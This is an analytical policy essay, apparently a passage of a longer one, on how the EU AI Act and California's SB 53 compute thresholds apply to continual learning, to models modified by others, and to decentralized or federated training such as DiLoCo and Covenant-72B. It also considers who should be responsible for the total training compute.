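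Under an earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a developer's modification of its own model would generally have created a distinct model with systemic risk if it used more than a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the compute from daily updates was added together, the example model would have become a new model, with its own risk assessment, about every 33 days.

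The final text is harder to evade, but it sets no fixed point for a full assessment. The developer must assess risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It is debatable how often a developer that updates its model every five hours must do the thorough checks.

The Commission may revise the guidelines as technology changes. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, one of them exactly a year after the original. But it describes the existing criterion for a general-purpose model, 10^23 operations, so the dates look more like an error than a sign of new rules for counting compute.

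### The one-third test for changes by others

Under a different European Commission test, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the "provider" responsible for the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The limit is relative to the original compute because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. The Commission describes this in its *General FAQ* as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

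If an outside company made the updates in the example, its total compute would pass a third of the original just after day 100. But the test refers to "the modification", and it is unclear whether successive updates count as one. If the company updated the model every five hours, each update would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.07% of the original compute. If each update were judged separately, the company would never become a provider. The test therefore affects continual learning only if the updates are added together.

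Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on another company's model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes further pre-training on a large code collection, followed by reinforcement learning. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor's own training would then have taken about three times the original compute, far more than a third. If Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5 is right, Composer 2's total is about 2.3 × 10^25, which is also above the European threshold for systemic risk.

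If a company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead. For a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25, which the updates in the example would reach on day 33. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22. A company modifying a model like Kimi K2.5 would therefore have a limit 58 times lower if it couldn't estimate the total than if it could.

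The final guidelines also leave a gap that the draft had closed. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the systemic-risk threshold, so the draft would have made the second company responsible. The final test normally would not, because the addition is less than a third of the original compute. The first company's model never crossed the threshold, so the Commission would have to designate the modified model or argue that this case is an exception to the test.

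*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces such problems to uncertainty in the Act about what a model is and how much change creates a new one. The AI Office has since answered common questions about modified models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, responsibility can depend on who has operational control as well as the size of the change.

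### California's shorter wording

SB 53 covers updates after release more clearly than the European rules do. It counts later training and other "material modifications", with no cut-off at deployment, so the example model would become a frontier model on day 700.

Its developer might fall under the law much sooner. The definition that the California Department of Technology reproduces covers a company that has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If the company planned two years of daily updates from the start, it arguably became a frontier developer when it began the original run. A company that decided on updates month by month could say it had no such intention until near the end. Two companies doing the same work would then have duties from different dates.

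A developer could also argue that an update of 0.07% is not "material". That argument should fail for reinforcement learning, which the law names, but might succeed for other small changes to the weights. The law also requires a transparency report for a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but it doesn't set a number for "substantially". After day 700, no single five-hour update would look substantial, although a year of updates together might be.

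There is no equivalent of the one-third test. Suppose a company adds 10^25 operations to someone else's model, which took 9.5 × 10^25 to train. The result seems to meet the definition of a frontier model. But whether a person is a frontier developer depends on the computing power that person has used or intends to use. This company has used only a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so on that reading there would be a frontier model but no frontier developer.

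### Four ways to keep the count

A legislature could count the updates differently. The table applies four rules to the example, in units of 10^25 FLOP, and treats the original run as complete on the day of release.

| Rule | At release | Day 100 | Day 300 | Day 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime total | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Latest daily update alone | 3.0 (original run) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
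| Total over the past 365 days | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Lifetime total, with old compute losing half its weight each year | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

**A lifetime total** is the only one of these that reaches 10^26. It accounts for slow accumulation, but it will eventually cover any model its developer keeps updating, even if the updates only add the latest news. A developer can also avoid reaching the threshold by starting again. On day 690, it could use another 3 × 10^25 operations to train a new model on the old one's answers. Neither California nor the EU would add the old model's training to the new total.

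**A total per update** catches a large retraining but misses gradual training. It also encourages developers to stay under the threshold by splitting their work into smaller updates, since they decide where each one begins and ends.

**A yearly window** counts only the compute used in the past year, so it measures how actively a developer is training its model. To stay above 10^26 operations on updates alone, the developer would have to use an average of more than 2.7 × 10^23 a day. The window fails badly for a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and then stopped learning. A year later, the law would no longer cover it, even though its weights and abilities would be unchanged.

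**A discount for old compute** works more smoothly. If u is the compute added each day and h the number of days in which old compute loses half its weight, the discounted total after t days is

S = C₀ × 2^(−t/h) + (u × h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

where C₀ is the original run. With a half-life of a year, the example levels off at 5.3 × 10^25. The idea has some logic, because later training does overwrite earlier learning. But O'Neill and colleagues found that retention depends heavily on the data used for later updates, which a fixed rate of decay ignores. A model that stops updating forgets nothing at all, yet its total would still halve every year.

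Better algorithms are a reason to give new operations more weight instead. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, one operation a year after release achieves as much as three did on release day. With this weighting, the example passes 10^26 after about 377 days instead of 700. But most measurements of efficiency come from training whole models, and the same gains may not apply to small updates.

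The lifetime total is the best of these rules for deciding whether a law covers a model, because a model does not lose its abilities after a fixed period. The yearly figure would be more useful in developers' reports, since it would show regulators which models are changing fastest.

### A million copies that learn separately

Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. A developer could go further and give each user a copy with its own weights. If the developer in the example divided its 10^23 operations a day equally among a million copies, each copy would get 10^17, enough to train on about 170,000 tokens a day.

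After 700 days, the developer has still used a total of 10^26 operations. But each copy has received only 7 × 10^19 on top of the original run, an increase of about 0.0002%. No copy benefits from the other copies' training, so adding up their compute would greatly exaggerate what each one can do. Counting each copy separately is more accurate, but a few copies may still learn something dangerous, and their totals would be no different from the rest.

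If the developer merges the copies, for example by averaging their weights, the European rules include the training behind all the merged weights, so the total jumps to 10^26 on the day of the merger. The developer should count the shared original run only once, because adding each copy's full history would inflate the total to 3 × 10^31. Even 10^26 may overstate the result of the merger, because averaging can lose some of what individual copies learned.

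If users instead download the copies and train them on their own machines, each user is an outside modifier. A user training at 10^17 operations a day would take about 270,000 years to exceed a third of the original compute.

### When answers to users become training data

The example model uses 2 × 10^24 operations to serve 10^13 tokens a day, 20 times as many as the daily update uses. The developer then trains on about 1.7 × 10^11 of those tokens, less than 2%. How much of the serving compute belongs in the training total?

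| What the developer counts | Operations a day | Days until the total passes 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the update | 10^23 | 700 |
| The update and the answers it trains on | 1.3 × 10^23 | 525 |
| The update and all answers to users | 2.1 × 10^24 | 33 |

The European rule for private synthetic data includes discarded samples, which seems to favour the last row, but the Commission's example concerns samples that a developer generates for training. Users would have asked for their answers anyway, so counting all of them would mostly measure how much people use the model.

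Leaving out all the serving compute would count too little. A developer could offer a free service mainly to collect data, and none of the compute used to produce that data would count. The middle row is a reasonable compromise. It also fits California's wording, because generating attempts is part of reinforcement learning, whoever asked for them. Developers would still have to record which conversations they used, and some could reduce the count by choosing their data before training instead of during it.

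### Why a larger total may not mean a more capable model

Much of the compute in continual learning goes into keeping a model useful, which may mean replacing old facts with new ones or fitting the model to its users' habits. If each update damages earlier learning, the developer may use later updates to repair it. An update can even make a model worse at its job while adding to its total training compute, as Composer's faulty commands show.

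Even perfectly productive updates would have a limited effect, because in Ho and colleagues' formula capability rises with the logarithm of compute. At their average rate, a 3.3-fold increase in compute, from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26, adds about 0.2 units of capability, a little less than a fifth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That estimate comes from models trained from scratch, so two years of small updates could well add less.

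A small update can also matter more than its size suggests. One day's compute in the example is enough to train on 170 billion tokens of hacking exercises. Even if this made the model much better at breaking into networks, its lifetime training compute would grow by only a third of one per cent.

A regulator could therefore use the total to schedule tests without treating it as a measure of ability. One rule would require a full round of dangerous-capability tests whenever the total had grown by a third since the last round. In the example, the tests would fall on days 100, 233, 411 and 648. The gaps lengthen because the total grows while the daily updates stay the same size, so the rule would also need a maximum interval, such as six months. Between rounds, the developer could run a short set of the same tests on every version before release, just as Cursor already checks Composer for lost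 coding ability, and bring the next full round forward if a score jumped.

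## Training spread over many machines and owners

Lawmakers wrote compute thresholds for a developer that trains a model on chips it owns or rents and can therefore answer for the total compute used. Some open projects pool chips from dozens of owners over the internet. Adding up the operations is still fairly easy, but it is less clear who should answer for the total.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

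In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the same batch of text. Each group calculates a change to the weights. The groups then average their changes and apply the result before any group starts the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other several times a second.

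In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe the hardware this takes. Chips in one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and machines in the same data centre exchange tens. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second, or less than 0.01 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange of updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days over home connections. The training needs some 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

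Ordinary training also stalls whenever a chip fails, because the others have to wait for it. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips. Volunteers' machines disconnect far more often, and without warning.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method in which the sites communicate hundreds of times less often:

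1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for about 500 steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site takes a copy of the updated model and the cycle repeats.

In its simplest form, the update is

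θ_new = θ_start − α × average(θ_start − θ_site)

where θ stands for the weights and α sets the size of the step. If a weight starts at 0.50 and two sites change it to 0.40 and 0.44, the average difference is 0.08. With α = 1, the new shared value is 0.42. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous updates, which worked better in tests.

DiLoCo trained a model of 150 million parameters across eight sites and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same data and compute communicated 500 times as often and reached a slightly worse 15.30.

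The method loses efficiency as more sites take part. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, and estimates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result. If so, a model trained across 10,000 sites with 6 × 10^26 operations would be about as capable as one trained in a single data centre with 10^26. A fixed threshold therefore applies to pooled training at a lower level of capability.

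In the original method, every site still waits for the slowest one before each merge. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Google that removes this wait. A central program merges whichever updates have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. The results matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, versus 58% for ordinary training that drops failed chips.

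Google is interested in linking its own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by one large company across distant sites from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a training run in which one company would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Such a run poses no new problem for a compute threshold, because the company adds up the operations at all its sites.

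### Federated learning

DiLoCo is a variant of federated averaging, a standard method of federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stay with their owners. Several hospitals, for example, could train a model together without showing each other their patients' records. A coordinator sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights. The coordinator then averages these changes.

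These changes can still reveal information about the records, so *Biscotti* (2018), a design for federated learning without a permanent coordinator, adds random noise to the changes. A trusted authority supplies the starting model and the settings, and the participants do the rest among themselves.

The legal total is the sum of the training compute all the hospitals use, just as it would be if they shared a data centre. But each hospital knows only its own share, so someone has to collect the figures.

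### The largest runs with separate owners

Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 on chips from approved contributors, with up to 14 groups of machines working at once. For INTELLECT-2, it took Alibaba's finished QwQ-32B model and spread further reinforcement learning over more than 800 machines. It trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

The table applies C = 6 × N × D to the pre-training runs. It includes Marin, an open research project, for comparison because Marin's computing power came from a single donor.

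| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved contributors |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants, open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, open to anyone |
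| Marin 535B | 23 billion active | 18 trillion (planned) | 2.5 × 10^24 | A foundation's gift |

The largest run across separate owners in the table is Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which ruled out home computers. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, compressed more than 146-fold. A validator program scored the updates by checking whether they reduced the model's error, and chose up to 20 for each round.

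Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. This shows that pooled training works at this size, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show that pooled training produces leading models.

Pluralis-8B, from July 2026, is newer but much smaller. Its contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards, which can't hold a large model. Avraham and colleagues therefore divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine one. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data centre would have.

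All four pooled runs are far below the thresholds for dangerous models. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American one. But Covenant-72B and Consilience each used more than 10^23 operations, the level at which the European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. So the EU already has to decide who is responsible for such models, although SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) notes exemptions for some open-source releases.

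### How far pooled training lags behind

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest runs overall. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with a recent 5-fold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, Epoch AI estimated, the gap would close in five and a half years. Neither of the pooled runs from 2026 in the table kept up the 20-fold pace. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience.

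Epoch AI lists slow connections, unreliable and mismatched machines, and lack of trust between participants as obstacles, but expects engineers to overcome them. It thinks the main limit is how much computing power such projects can gather. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A network of that size could train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that Bitcoin's machines and sites are worth $30 billion, which could pay for a data centre able to train a model with about 3 × 10^27 operations.

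The existing networks are smaller. Epoch AI estimated the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but the batch sizes and timings Lidin and colleagues reported imply that the run itself averaged only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed, reaching 10^25 operations would take four and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that pooled training will catch up with the frontier this decade. Pooled runs could still matter for these laws without catching up, because the legal thresholds are fixed. If the compute used in the largest pooled run grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it would pass 10^25 in about a year and 10^26 in less than two. At 5-fold a year, it would pass 10^25 in about two years and 10^26 in about three.

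### A hundred contributors with one per cent each

Suppose one group directs a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, and a hundred contributors each supply one per cent of it. The model is above both thresholds, but each contributor has supplied only 2 × 10^24 operations, which is below both.

The EU places the duties on the model's "provider", usually whoever develops or commissions the model and puts it on the market. When several organisations develop a model together, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the duties usually fall on either the whole group or the member that coordinates it, depending partly on their contracts. A website that only hosts the finished model doesn't become its provider. The hundred contributors would therefore normally have no duties of their own, and the directing group would be responsible for the full 2 × 10^26.

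California's law is less explicit. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a frontier developer is one that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. The group directing the training fits that description. But the definition also refers to the computing power the person has used or intends to use, and the group may own no chips and does hardly any of the arithmetic. One round of training Covenant-72B took about 9 × 10^19 operations, while averaging 17 updates takes only about 10^12.

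The better reading is that a group uses computing power when it decides what the chips do, whoever owns them. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider is plainly the one training the model. The same is true when the computing power is donated. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) thanks the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation for the computing power for the project's largest run, but nobody would say that the foundation trained the model.

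On this reading, existing projects have an obvious trainer. Covenant AI chose the model's design and data, changed the training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, fine-tuned the model and published the weights. Pluralis is a harder case. Avraham and colleagues say that no single entity owns or orchestrates the machines, but a gatekeeper program admits each machine and assigns it a stage, and Pluralis hosts the services that save and monitor the run.

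A system like Biscotti would be an even harder case. Its trusted authority arguably "initiated the training" by handing out the starting model, but gave no further directions. A court might treat the participants as a single association if they had agreed on enough to count as one.

The total compute can also be unclear. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting updates to Covenant-72B, but the validator used updates from only 16.9. If the others each used as much compute, counting it would raise the total from 4.8 × 10^23 to about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The rejected updates did not change the weights, so there is a good case for leaving out their compute, as the EU does with failed experiments.

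### Successive groups and merged models

Sometimes nobody directs all of a model's training. Suppose one group pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and an unrelated group then adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, exceeds the American threshold, but neither group has exceeded it alone, so California might again have a frontier model without a frontier developer. In the EU, the second group would become the provider because it added more than a third of the original compute.

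INTELLECT-2's training was divided both between developers and among machine owners. Alibaba trained the starting model and Prime Intellect directed the reinforcement learning, much of which ran on other people's machines. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. Their owners were only running a model, although California's compute count, which includes reinforcement learning, would arguably cover those operations. If each owner's activity were assessed separately, most of the reinforcement learning could fail to count as anyone's training.

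Merging raises a similar problem. Suppose two laboratories start from the same public model, which took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, and each adds another 4 × 10^25, for a total of 8 × 10^25 per model. A third party downloads both models and averages their weights. If the shared start is counted once, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the averaging took less than a second of arithmetic on one chip.

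It is unclear whether the third party would become a provider in the EU. If only the averaging counts as the modification, it uses far too little compute to make the third party a provider. If the training behind the merged-in weights also counts, the modification uses half as much compute as the first laboratory's total, which is enough. In California, none of the three has used more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading none is a frontier developer.

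Douillard and colleagues point out that DiLoCo reduces to "souping", a simple way of merging finished models, if the sites average their weights only once, at the end. Legal treatment should therefore depend on whether the participants planned the work together, not on how often they merged their weights. If they planned it together, the result is one training run with one compute total. Without a joint plan, the laboratories may not know that someone has combined their models.

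### Who should answer for the total

A law could assign all the training compute to the coordinator, assign it all to whoever releases the model, or divide it among the contributors according to how much each supplied. The table applies these three rules to the American threshold.

| Case | Coordinator | Whoever releases it | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred equal contributors; the coordinator releases the model (2 × 10^26) | Coordinator, from the start | Coordinator, at release | Nobody |
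| The same run, but the group keeps the model for its own use | Coordinator | Nobody | Nobody |
| One group pre-trains; an unrelated group adds reinforcement learning and releases the model (1.2 × 10^26) | Nobody | Second group | Nobody |
| A third party merges two public models and releases the result (1.2 × 10^26) | Nobody | Third party | Nobody |

**Dividing the total into shares** leaves nobody responsible in any of these cases. Even if the first run had only two equal contributors, each would have exactly 10^26 operations, and the law applies only above that number. Shares can also make the wrong party responsible. A donor that supplied 60% of the chips for the first run would have a share of 1.2 × 10^26 and would have the duties, although it might know nothing about the model. A contributor that joined for an afternoon can't write a safety framework or test the finished model.

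Assigning the total training compute to the coordinator works best for planned runs, because the coordinator knows the intended size before training begins, sets the rules for taking part and can arrange tests. This approach fails when separate groups build on each other's work without a common plan.

**Assigning it to whoever releases the model** covers those unplanned cases, but it takes effect too late to require precautions during training, and never takes effect if the group doesn't release the model. Whoever releases the model may also know little about how others trained it. In Covenant-72B, every participant held a full copy of the model during training, so any of them could have published it first.

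A sensible law would hold the coordinator responsible, or whoever releases the model if nobody coordinated the training. It would still not cover a network that has no coordinator and runs its model only for its own members. Pluralis is moving toward this kind of network, since it wants the weights to stay divided among the contributors permanently. The law would need to make such a group responsible as a whole, as the EU can do with a consortium, and require it to name someone to act for it.

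A named coordinator may not be able to carry out every duty. In California, a volunteer project above the threshold would have only the lighter duties unless its coordinator met the revenue test. The EU would require the coordinator to protect a systemic-risk model against theft, which is hardly possible if 70 participants have had copies of the weights. Splitting the model among contributors, as Pluralis does, makes theft harder, but the coordinator then needs their machines to run the safety tests.
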